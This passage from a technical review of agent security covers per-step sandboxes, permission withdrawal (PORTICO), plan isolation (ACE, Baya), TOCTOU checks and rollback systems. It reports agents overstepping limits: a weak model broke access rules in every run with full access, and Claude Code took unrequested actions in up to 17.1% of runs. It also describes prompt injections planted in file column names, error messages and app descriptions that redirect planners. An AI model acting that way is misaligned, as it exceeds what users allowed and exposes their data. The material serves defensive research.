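Running time increases much more if every command gets its own sandbox. If the agent needs 20 attempts to fit the forecast, reloading the library and the table for each attempt takes 120 seconds in total instead of 6. With the 19 additional sandbox starts, the extra time comes to 133 seconds, which is longer than the whole task takes in one sandbox. The procedure in the paper creates a container for each piece of code, so an operator who follows it literally could face this delay. Keeping one sandbox for all the commands within a step of the plan usually makes more sense.

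An operator could avoid the copying by attaching one storage volume to all five sandboxes. But every step would then have access to every file, including any the malicious library had left behind.

### Four things that cross from one step to the next

Some files have to pass from one sandbox to the next, or the agent could not build on its earlier work. Starting each step in a fresh sandbox at least lets the operator choose which files pass. A program outside the sandbox can also check them, for example by accepting the output of step 3 only if it is a table with the expected columns. This check would catch a program hidden in place of the table, but not a false sales figure in the table.

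Running processes end with the sandbox. This removes malware that is waiting in the background, but some tasks need a process to continue, such as a database server or a browser that has logged in to a website. *TenonAgent* (2026) sets out when software can safely remove a sandbox between two actions and rebuild it later:

- Software outside the sandbox keeps the conversation and the record of progress.
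- Each action runs as a new process and does not rely on a server, connection or open session from an earlier one.
- All files that later actions need are in designated folders.
- The last action and every process it started have ended.

If a task breaks one of these rules, *TenonAgent* keeps the sandbox. Saving the running processes as well would mean saving their memory. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) measured a median peak memory use of about 0.8 gigabytes per sandbox, but up to 28 gigabytes while an agent was compiling and testing software. At the speed assumed above, copying out 28 gigabytes would take almost five minutes.

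Permissions include access tokens, open network addresses and approvals that the user has given. Destroying a sandbox destroys its copy of a token, but any copy made elsewhere still works. A token in an environment variable is easily copied, because programs pass these variables on to the programs they start, as *Quine* (2026) explains. Canceling the token may not be enough either. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) warns that a service may already have accepted work under it. If the agent used the token in step 5 to schedule a weekly email of the report, the emails could continue after the token expires.

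The model's own context is the easiest of the four to overlook because it is outside the sandbox. If the agent prints part of the sales file in step 3, an ordinary agent loop still has that text in the prompt in step 5, when the agent has the upload tool, even if every step runs in a perfect sandbox. In one of their code examples, Del Rosario and colleagues create a temporary agent for each step, with only that step's tool. This helps if the new agent receives only its own instructions and the data it needs, rather than the whole conversation.

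### Why a new plan lets outside text back in

Even when each step has its own temporary agent, the software keeps a record of what has happened, which a planner needs if the plan fails. Del Rosario and colleagues give the re-planning model the original goal, the old plan, and the completed steps with their results. Some of those results contain text from outside, so the planner may read planted text while it can add steps and choose tools.

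An attacker may be able to cause the failure that leads to a new plan. For example, an unexpected column name in the supplier's file could crash the cleaning script and appear in the error message. If the name contains an instruction to send the raw data to another address, the planner reads that instruction while deciding what to do next.

One solution is to write alternatives into the original plan, such as "if the file is a PDF, use the PDF reader", so the executor can choose between them without asking the planner. But someone has to anticipate each problem, and agents are useful partly because they can handle unexpected ones.

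Benchmarks have mostly not tested this difficulty. *Trident* (2026) reports that only 20 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used prompt injection benchmark, require the agent to choose actions based on data it finds along the way. A defense can therefore score well on AgentDojo without ever changing its plan. The paper introduces another benchmark, ReplanInject, in which 43 of 45 tasks require the agent to take part of its plan from untrusted content that also contains the attack.

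### ACE: planning without seeing the tools

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, protect the plan not only from what tools return but also from the tools' own descriptions. Their system, ACE, is for agents that use apps from many developers. A malicious app could describe itself in a way that persuades the planner to choose it, or to ignore a competitor. ACE works as follows:

1. A model reads only the user's request and writes a short program with placeholder apps. To summarize a document, it might invent one app that loads documents and another that summarizes text. It does not know which apps the user has.
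2. Another model matches the placeholders with installed apps. It judges each pair separately, so that one app's description cannot affect the decision about another. If several combinations would work, ACE prefers one that needs fewer permissions.
3. An ordinary program checks where data will go. If the plan sends bank details to an email app that may handle only personal information, ACE rejects it.
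4. Each app runs in its own Docker container and receives only the data it needs. Apps cannot contact one another directly, and a trusted program called the orchestrator passes on their messages and checks that each has the expected type.

In tests on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases in which an app returns a malicious instruction, none of the instructions made ACE run an attacker's app. This result follows almost directly from the design, because ACE never puts an app's output into the prompt of its planning models.

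The added safety made ACE less useful. With the best combination of models, it completed 75.2% of the users' requests. It chose the right app for 82.1% of them, and 91.7% of those apps ran correctly, so most failures came from matching requests to apps. InjecAgent's requests are also simple: each involves one ordinary app, and according to *Trident*, none of the tasks depends on what a tool returns. The test is therefore weak evidence of how ACE would handle a long plan whose later steps depend on earlier results.

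ACE also relies on users to label their sensitive data correctly, because it cannot detect leaks of mislabeled data. Li and colleagues exclude container escapes from their analysis, so an operator who expects hostile code would need a stronger sandbox for each app.

### Baya: a program written before the first page loads

Websites are harder to plan for than apps, because an agent often discovers what it can do on a page only after opening it. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* by listing each site's functions in advance. Their agent, Baya, then writes a complete Python program before reading anything from the live site.

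For a task like updating a user's profile, Baya goes through these stages:

1. A coding agent in a sandbox without network access searches the list for the functions it needs.
2. It writes the program and tests it against imitation responses.
3. A separate process runs the program on the real website. Text from the site can fill in variables or decide between branches that the program already has, but it cannot add new actions.
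4. If the program fails, the coding agent receives the old program and a restricted error message. It can revise the program up to three times.

The restricted message is a partial answer to the re-planning problem. It can report, for instance, that a search filter does not exist, but it must not include product descriptions, usernames or any other text written by website users. If one of the site's functions broke this rule, for example by repeating a customer's review in an error message, user-written text would get through. Chow and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that the functions are trustworthy.

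They compared Baya with ordinary agent loops on 581 tasks across four test websites, and on simulated attacks across two of them. One of the loops had the same prepared functions as Baya as well as a browser, and the other had only a browser:

| | Baya | Loop with functions and browser | Loop with browser only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 77.8% | 66.7% | 55.1% |
| Attacks that influenced the agent | 0% | 16.2% | 25.5% |
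| Average time per task | 327 s | 87 s | 60 s |
| Average cost per task | $0.70 | $0.34 | $0.16 |

Encouragingly, the safer agent also completed more tasks, though the size of its advantage depended on the model. It beat the better of the two loops by 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but by only 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. This may be partly because writing one complete program suits models that are good at coding.

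The attack figures are higher than the rate of successful attacks because they count every case in which planted text influenced what the agent did, even if the attack then failed. Attacks on the ordinary loops fully succeeded in only one combination of model, website and agent, at a rate of 5.6% (two of 36 attempts). An incomplete attack can still do damage, but the test included few complete ones for Baya to prevent.

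Baya cannot do a task such as "find the email from my boss and do whatever it says", because the actions depend on text that it must not follow. Chow and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found no tasks of this kind in the benchmark they used, but real requests probably include some. They also had to prepare each site's functions by hand, and they did not try to prevent attackers from changing the outcome of a task, for example by tricking the agent into buying a counterfeit product.

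The forecasting agent's program, written in advance, would handle a missing sales figure if it had a branch for that. If the file turned out to be a scanned PDF, the planner would receive only a report that the program could not read it. That might be enough for the planner to try a PDF reader, but not to correct for an unusual layout.

### PORTICO: permissions that end with the subtask

ACE and Baya mainly protect the plan, while PORTICO limits how long an agent keeps a permission. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the title phrase for a permission that remains available after the part of the task that needed it has ended.

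In one example, a coding agent has to add a timeout setting to one source file and carry it over into another:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests.
2. It asks for the second file. PORTICO checks the request against a contract, a list of rules that someone wrote before the task began, and grants temporary access.
3. The agent edits the file and runs the tests.
4. When the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the access. If the agent tries to use it again, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

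The model cannot keep a permission by claiming to still need it. PORTICO acts only on trusted events, such as the result of a test that it started itself or a person's approval. In the forecasting task, the contract could close access to the package registry as soon as the library was installed.

Santos-Grueiro first tried 17 scenarios in which forbidden files or actions were within easy reach. The main model was Qwen3-Coder 30B, which is much weaker than the best current models. With full access, the agent broke the rules in every run. A basic sandbox, which confined it to the project and restricted its network access, reduced the rate only to 86%, while PORTICO reduced it to zero.

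That zero needs careful interpretation because the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what counted as a violation. It shows that PORTICO enforces its rules, but not that people can write good ones. The comparison with the sandbox is more informative because it shows that a boundary around the whole project can allow many unnecessary actions inside it.

To isolate the effect of withdrawing permissions, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to use an old permission, PORTICO blocked it all ten times and the other version allowed it all ten.

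Withdrawing permissions can also interfere with legitimate work. On ordinary coding tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with the basic sandbox. In another 42 tests on real projects, they succeeded in 31 with PORTICO and in all 42 when they kept their permissions for the whole task. Some contracts had revoked access too early, and some models did not request it again.

In the main test on real projects, agents under every setup, including full access, completed all 14 tasks without breaking a rule, so PORTICO made no difference to safety. The experiments therefore show what an old permission allows, but not how often an agent would misuse one in everyday work.

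PORTICO does not clear the model's memory, so content from the second file may remain there and the agent could repeat it in a later message. PORTICO also controls only actions that go through its own tools, so it needs a sandbox underneath to block other routes.

### Checks that go out of date

An agent may check something in one step and rely on the result in a later one, after the facts have changed. Suppose the forecasting agent confirms that only the finance team can open the folder on the company's drive, but a colleague makes the folder public before the agent uploads the report. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. A fresh sandbox cannot prevent it because the folder is outside the sandbox, and the time needed to start the sandbox slightly lengthens the gap between the check and the upload.

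Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built TOCTOU-Bench from 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that 56 of these tasks were vulnerable. They then tried three countermeasures with GPT-4o:

- A model rewrote the user's request to discourage plans with a risky gap. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor looked for pairs of tools that could form an unsafe check and use. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's own action sequences, but only 14% in the sequences that the agent planned.
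- The software combined such a pair of tools into one, so the model did not have to think between the two calls. In one test environment, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

Using all three together reduced the share of completed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8% and the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds.

The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It probably includes only the runs the monitor flagged. The monitor's 14% detection rate corresponds to about eight of the 56 vulnerable tasks, and eight is 12% of 66. If so, the improvement to 8% means that flagged runs fell from eight to five, and both percentages leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

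Shortening the gap is the more convincing result, but it works only when nothing slow happens in between. If a manager has to approve the forecast before the upload, the gap can last overnight. The agent then has to check the folder again immediately before uploading, or use a service that checks and uploads in one operation.

The same problem can occur within a single action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies web pages that change after an agent has chosen where to click but before the click takes effect.

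### Is one sandbox per task enough?

Agents usually use one sandbox per task. The software creates a container when the task starts and removes it at the end, according to *Planarian* (2026). *TideSand* (2026) explains that the sandbox has to keep files, processes and memory throughout the task because later actions build on earlier ones. Unlike Del Rosario and colleagues, *I-PTC* (2026) replaces a tool that created a fresh sandbox for each call with one that keeps variables and loaded libraries for the whole task. If a script fails halfway, the agent can continue from the last line that worked instead of starting again.

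There is also a security argument for keeping one sandbox. All five forecasting steps serve the same user and purpose, and the malicious library reaches step 4 in either design. An operator can block access to the registry after step 2 without replacing the sandbox, and a proxy can keep the access token outside the sandbox, as an optional setting in Claude Code does. Five sandboxes also need five sets of rules, which gives the operator more chances to make a mistake.

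This argument is strongest when a task involves no sensitive data or credentials, or when everything it installs comes from a trusted image. It is weaker for the forecasting task. Changing the network rules after step 2 does not stop a background program already running, and that program can use whatever access a later step opens. Once the drive's address is open in step 5, the program could send requests through the same proxy as the upload, even without seeing the token. PORTICO's tests also suggest that a single boundary around a project gives an agent much more access than it needs at any moment.

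Much of the benefit in the five-sandbox version comes from giving each step different permissions, and an operator can do some of that in one sandbox. A fresh sandbox also guarantees that old processes are gone. Nobody seems to have measured how much each contributes. Of the 39 papers that Rashidi reviewed, five were on isolation and six on permission systems. None of the 11 compared isolation with permission systems on a shared benchmark, so readers cannot tell which stops more attacks or whether they work better together.

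Santos-Grueiro's comparison with a basic sandbox comes close, but it used tasks and rules designed for PORTICO. Rashidi's review suggests that the comparison is missing from the research but doesn't prove it, because Rashidi did not search exhaustively and put each paper in only one category, even if it combined several methods.

Rashidi does identify a useful connection between PORTICO and TOCTOU-Bench. In both, software checks a permission or the state of a file once and then relies on the result indefinitely. A new sandbox solves this only if the operator also reconsiders the permissions and repeats the checks. If the software automatically gives every new sandbox the same token and open addresses, the old permissions remain in effect.

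Neither approach is designed to stop another kind of error, in which the agent takes actions that nobody asked for. Rashidi cites a benchmark in which Claude Code did this in up to 17.1% of runs when the prompt did not state the limits of the task, and in none when it did. If step 5 needs permission to write to the company's drive, the agent could also use that permission to tidy up last month's reports. To prevent this, the operator would have to restrict the token to creating one new file, or let an ordinary program do the upload.

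For the forecasting task, two sandboxes seem a sensible compromise. As with Pyodide, ordinary programs outside the sandboxes could handle the download and the upload. The agent could install the library in one sandbox with access to the registry, then clean the data and fit the forecast in another with no network access. On the illustrative figures, this would take about 124 seconds, only five fewer than with five sandboxes, because the sales file and the library still have to be copied. It would save more time if the agent needed many attempts at cleaning or fitting, since it could make them all in the same sandbox without reloading the files.

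## DeltaBox and Planarian: saving and undoing an agent's steps

Fresh sandboxes limit what one step can pass to the next, but they do not undo a step that went wrong. Suppose in step 3 of the forecasting task, the agent deletes every sale without a postcode and writes the result over the sales file. A new sandbox would not bring the missing sales back. The agent needs a snapshot (a saved copy of the sandbox's state at one moment) and a way to return to it, called a rollback.

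Few systems offer this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Why files and memory have to match

Running programs keep data in memory as well as in files on disk. An agent may leave a Python session open between commands to avoid reloading the sales data each time. Suppose the session holds a table of 10,000 rows when the software takes a snapshot. The faulty cleaning script then cuts the table in memory to 8,000 rows and saves it over the file.

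If the software restores only the files, the sales file has 10,000 rows again but the Python session still has 8,000. The next time the agent saves the table, it puts the error back on disk. If the software restores only the memory, the session has all 10,000 rows, but any other program that opens the file gets the shortened version.

Some coding agents reset their files with Git, which does not restore memory. To restore memory as well, they have to restart and repeat every earlier action. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took about 14 seconds per rollback in tests, almost none of it spent copying files.

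### How DeltaBox saves and restores a step

DeltaBox is a sandbox that restores files and memory together within milliseconds. It saves only what each step changes, because a typical step changes very little. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei found that each step in the coding tasks they measured changed on average 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the files.

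DeltaBox stores files in layers, much as Docker does. Each snapshot makes the current writable layer read-only and puts an empty one on top, so later changes cannot affect the saved files. DeltaBox modifies OverlayFS, Linux's standard layered file system, so that it can rearrange layers while programs have files open, which the standard version cannot do. Switching layers during a rollback takes 0.19 milliseconds. When a program edits a large file, DeltaBox copies only the 4-kilobyte blocks that change.

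For memory, DeltaBox uses fork, a Unix operation that copies a process. The copy is quick because both processes share the same memory at first. The kernel duplicates a piece of memory only when one of them changes it.

A snapshot happens between two actions:

1. The agent's process finishes an action and waits for the model's next message.
2. The process copies itself, and DeltaBox pauses the copy.
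3. DeltaBox freezes the writable file layer and adds a new one.
4. In the background, a tool called CRIU writes the changed memory to disk as a reserve copy.

DeltaBox lists a snapshot as available only after it has saved the matching files and memory, so a crash halfway through cannot leave the agent with an incomplete one. A rollback then works like this:

1. DeltaBox ends the current process.
2. It switches the files back to the layers recorded in the snapshot.
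3. It makes a new process from the paused copy, which can happen at the same time as the switch.
4. When both are ready, it gives the new process its next command.

The wait before the last step prevents the restored process from working on the wrong files.

Paused copies take up memory. In one test without limits, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 snapshots. DeltaBox can discard some of the copies and restore from disk instead. Restoring from disk took 9.29 milliseconds in the tests. DeltaBox also has to restore from disk if the agent's process has other threads or child processes running.

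DeltaBox runs inside a Firecracker microVM, but a rollback doesn't restore the guest kernel or files outside the task's folder. If a malicious library from step 2 had written a file elsewhere in the microVM, that file would still be there after the rollback.

### When a faster rollback matters

Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects. The agent looked for fixes by tree search, which means that it tried a change, returned to an earlier point, tried another and continued from the most promising. A search of 30 rounds needed 26.4 snapshots and 27.8 rollbacks on average. The researchers replayed recorded searches on DeltaBox and on two sandboxes that save whole virtual machines, E2B and Tencent's CubeSandbox:

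| Sandbox | Average time to save | Average time to roll back |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms, hidden while the model is thinking | 1.86 ms |
| E2B | 1,072.0 ms | 424.7 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |

These averages imply that E2B and CubeSandbox each spend about 40 seconds per search saving and restoring state. DeltaBox's rollbacks add about 0.05 seconds. Depending on the project, managing state took 39–51% of total time with the other two sandboxes and 1–2% with DeltaBox.

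DeltaBox is faster partly because it restores only one process inside a running virtual machine, whereas E2B and CubeSandbox restore the entire machine. Those two systems also usually give each branch of a search its own virtual machine. DeltaBox's branches share a kernel, so a kernel flaw could let one branch interfere with another.

A forecasting agent that rolls back once would save less than a second, which few people would notice. The difference matters for searches with dozens of rollbacks and for reinforcement learning, where many attempts start from the same state. Dong and colleagues estimate that when training waits for 16 or 64 sandboxes to start, DeltaBox would keep the GPUs busy 95–97% of the time, compared with 66–67% for E2B and 47–57% for CubeSandbox.

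### Forking a running session with TimeTravelContainer

DeltaBox needs a microVM and a modified file system in the guest kernel, which users of a shared computing cluster often cannot install. In *TimeTravelContainer*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) avoid both requirements by extending gVisor, whose Sentry already tracks a container's processes, files and connections. They added live forking, an operation that copies the whole container while it is running.

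The forecasting agent could load the library and the cleaned table once, fork the session three times and fit a different model in each copy. The copies share memory and files until one of them makes a change, so three copies need much less than three times the memory.

Guo and colleagues tested this with chip-design programs, which are slow to start and keep gigabytes of data in memory. For one design, saving a session, starting the program again and loading the saved data took 86.5 seconds, while a fork took 1.03 seconds. Six forked copies used 7.5 gigabytes in total instead of 25.1. After each copy had done some work, the total was 12.2 gigabytes instead of 27.9.

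These tests excluded the model's inference time. Completing that design would also speed up much less than cloning did, because routing its wires takes far longer than copying the session. Forking helped most when a slow program would otherwise have had to restart for every small experiment. In another test, ten rounds of layout repairs on a large design took 2.5 hours instead of 23.7.

The one-second figure and DeltaBox's 1.86 milliseconds come from very different programs, so they are weak evidence of which method is faster. In their comparison of existing systems, Guo and colleagues mark DeltaBox down for changing the kernel. DeltaBox does change the guest kernel, but not the host's.

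Forking a session also copies anything harmful in it. If a malicious library has left a program running in the background, every copy will have that program, along with any access token in memory.

### AgentRewind and the model's own memory

The model's conversation history also has to match the restored sandbox. Otherwise the model may read that it has already cleaned the table and go straight to the forecast, even though the rollback removed the cleaned table.

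*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the conversation and the files to the same earlier point. When the agent is stuck, it asks for a list of earlier points, chooses one and writes a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the files, removes everything in the conversation after that point and adds the note. It does not rerun earlier commands, so an email sent before the chosen point is not sent again.

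The researchers built a benchmark of 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. After every failed submission, the agent learned which requirement it had failed first. They also switched off parts of AgentRewind to see how much each contributed. These are the results with GPT-5.4:

| What the agent could restore | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it carried on from where it was | 62.2% |
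| Files and conversation, with a note | 87.8% |
| Files only, with a note | 65.9% |
| Conversation only, with a note | 43.9% |
| Files and conversation, without a note | 51.2% |

Restoring only the conversation was worse than restoring nothing, probably because the model no longer had a record of changes that were still on disk. Leaving out the note was also worse than restoring nothing, since the agent could lose the record of why it had failed and repeat the mistake.

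In one task, the agent had to repair a library for astronomy images and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. It ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six. An agent that carried on could not recreate the files exactly. An agent that started over recovered the files but lost its repairs, and it still had not finished after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the mistake, kept its repairs and completed the task.

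The benchmark probably suits AgentRewind unusually well, because many of the tasks involve hard-to-reverse operations. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%, a gain of four tasks. AgentRewind also restores only the files in the agent's working folder, so a running Python session could keep the wrong table.

The note may describe a state that no longer exists after the rollback. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns of this problem and points out that AgentRewind does not explicitly check for it. The note could also bring back a prompt injection. If text planted in the sales file caused the failure, removing that text from the conversation helps, but the misled model writes the note and might include the attacker's instruction.

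### Planarian and changes in outside services

None of these three systems can undo a change in an outside service. *Planarian* gives the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report on the corrections. If a rollback removes only the report, the corrections remain in the database with no local record of them.

Planarian, from researchers at Imperial College London, the Indian Institute of Science and Microsoft, tries to restore both. It has three basic operations:

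- A snapshot saves the sandbox's files and processes, together with the agent's position in a log of its calls to outside services.
- A rollback restores the sandbox and reverses the outside changes made since the snapshot.
- A fork starts a separate copy of the sandbox, so the agent can try an alternative without disturbing the original.

Planarian reverses an outside change with a compensating action, a new request that cancels the effect of an earlier one. *POLAR* (2026) traces this idea to the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987 for long-running database work. A saga divides a long job into smaller transactions, each with another transaction that can reverse it.

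In Planarian, calls to outside services go through a proxy. Suppose the agent changes the price in a database row from 10 to 12:

1. The proxy checks whether it knows how to reverse the request. If not, it refuses the request before anything happens.
2. It saves the old price, makes the change and records which row it affected. The database treats all three operations as a single transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do.
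3. It adds the compensating action, which sets the price back to 10, to its log.

During a rollback, Planarian stops the sandbox and runs the compensating actions from newest to oldest. If the agent changed a price from 10 to 12 and then to 15, this order returns it to 10. Planarian then restores the files, and it restores the processes last so that none of them can run while the rest of the state is still changing.

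Unlike AgentRewind, Planarian keeps the entire conversation. After a rollback, it adds a message describing the restored state and what happened in earlier attempts. This preserves more information but also leaves old tool results in the prompt, including any planted text.

Forking a sandbox is harder when it uses an outside service such as a database, because both copies would be changing the same data. Planarian therefore blocks the new copy from using the proxy unless the database can create separate branches.

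Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the agent's records. If a colleague had corrected the price to 11 after the agent's mistake, setting it back to 10 would erase the correction. The prototype's compensating actions work only for SQL databases. A calendar or a shared drive would need its own code to reverse each kind of request.

### What Planarian costs and what it gains

The researchers recorded agents' actions and replayed them with and without Planarian, including the time spent waiting for the model. For the first two sets of tasks, they also tested a version that saved a full copy each time:

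| Tasks | Extra time with Planarian | Extra time with full copies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system-administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 software build and configuration tasks | Less than 3% | 59% |
| 50 database tasks | 3% | Not tested |

Planarian's overhead is low partly because, like DeltaBox, it does much of its work while the agent waits for the model, so a faster model would make the overhead more noticeable. Only the database tasks involved compensating actions, and the tests measured the overhead of these actions but not how reliably they work on real company services.

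The researchers also tested whether rollback could improve an agent's results. In a Mario platform game, an agent that could return to an earlier point after dying scored 15 times as much within 100 steps as one that could not. In Flappy Bird and a simplified version of Minecraft, it scored only 1.4 times as much. An agent that took snapshots but never used them also scored higher than the ordinary agent, so some of the improvement may be a side effect of taking snapshots, which can change a game's timing.

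### What step 5 leaves behind

A compensating action can delete the report that the agent uploaded in step 5, but a manager may already have read it and ordered stock based on a wrong forecast. Similarly, *Can You Undo It?* (2026) does not treat restoring a local file as proof that the disclosure of a secret has been undone.

| What happened | What can reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
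| The agent overwrote the cleaned table | A rollback of the sandbox | Nothing, if no other program used the table |
| The agent uploaded a wrong report | Deleting the report | Copies, and decisions by people who read it |
| Malicious code sent the access token to a stranger | Canceling the token | Anything the stranger did with it first |
| Malicious code sent the sales figures to a stranger | Nothing | The stranger still has the figures |

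Planarian refuses requests it cannot reverse, but this rule does not fully solve the problem. The proxy could reasonably classify an upload as reversible because it can delete the file, but it could not detect who had read the report. A strict version of the rule would also block all email, which is impractical for many office agents.

It makes more sense to treat such actions differently from the start. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance whether each action is fully reversible, partly reversible or irreversible, and requiring explicit permission for the irreversible ones. An operator can also delay an action's effect. For example, the agent could put the report in a folder that only the analyst can open, and an ordinary program could publish it after the analyst approves. Until then, deleting the report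 would undo the upload for everyone except the analyst.

### Restoring without spending the same approval twice

A rollback can also cause errors, because the restored agent may have no record of what it has already done outside the sandbox. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks that exploit this by making an agent repeat an action or use a permission it has already used up.

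*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent takes a snapshot before asking for approval. The school approves one purchase, and the agent authorizes payment to a supplier. It then returns to the snapshot to look at another supplier, and merges that work into the current task. Software that checks only the restored files might request a second approval or pay both suppliers.

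The researchers' solution is a record of past actions that the agent cannot change. Before the software restores a snapshot, forks a task or merges two branches, a checker does the following:

1. It works out from the record what the changed task would look like and which results the task still has to make possible.
2. It lists every order of the remaining calls that would finish the task within the rules.
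3. It removes any order that could leave a required result with no permitted way to finish, and repeats this until there is nothing more to remove.
4. If any orders are left, they are exactly what the agent may do. If none are left, the checker returns a proof that no safe way to make the change exists.

In the laptop example, the restored request for approval refers to the approval the school has already given, so the agent reuses that approval. The first payment also stays on record, and the rules forbid a second payment.

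Zheng and colleagues prove that the checker accepts a change exactly when there is a safe way to carry it out. They also prove that it needs four kinds of information: the structure of the task and its required results, which calls refer to the same action, what the agent has already received permission to do, and which rules apply to calls made during the change. If any one of these is missing, two situations that need opposite answers can look identical to the checker.

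Plans that are safe separately can conflict when merged, so the merged task must be checked too. Suppose a company's rules allow a normal software release, which needs approval before deployment, and an emergency release, which is deployed first and reported afterward. If a merged task has to keep both possible, deploying before approval would rule out the normal release, but forbidding that would rule out the emergency one. The checker therefore rejects the merge.

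The proof assistant Lean has verified the central part of the method. In tests with 2 to 128 possible results, the checker took at most 53.47 milliseconds to accept a change. However, the number of possible orders can grow quickly, from 720 for six calls that can happen in any order to more than 3.6 million for ten.

"Safe" here means that the agent follows its rules, so the checker would approve a foolish purchase if the school's rules allowed it. Every outside call must also go through the checker's software, which needs a complete model of the possible calls. This design suits a purchasing procedure better than an agent that writes its own programs and can contact any website.

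### Why rollback does not replace isolation

Rollback repairs damage after a harmful step but doesn't prevent the step. Suppose the malicious library from step 2 sends the sales figures to a stranger during step 3. Returning to a snapshot from before step 2 removes the library, but the stranger keeps the figures. Blocking network access in step 3 would have kept the figures in the sandbox, but it would not restore the sales that the faulty cleaning script deleted, as a rollback would.

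Undoing a mistake also depends on noticing it. In the file incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent usually carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. AgentRewind's agents had a checking program that reported their failures. Some problems can be hard to notice, since a wrong forecast may look normal and secretly copying data leaves the original unchanged.

Choosing the right snapshot can also be difficult. Unlike a fresh sandbox, DeltaBox and Planarian are designed to restore running processes, so returning to a snapshot taken after step 2 may restart the malicious library's background program.

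For the forecasting task, the operator could take one snapshot before installing the library and another before cleaning the data. If the agent makes a mistake while cleaning, it can return to the second snapshot without having to reinstall the library. If the library turns out to be malicious, the agent has to return to the first snapshot, and the operator should revoke any access token the library could have reached.
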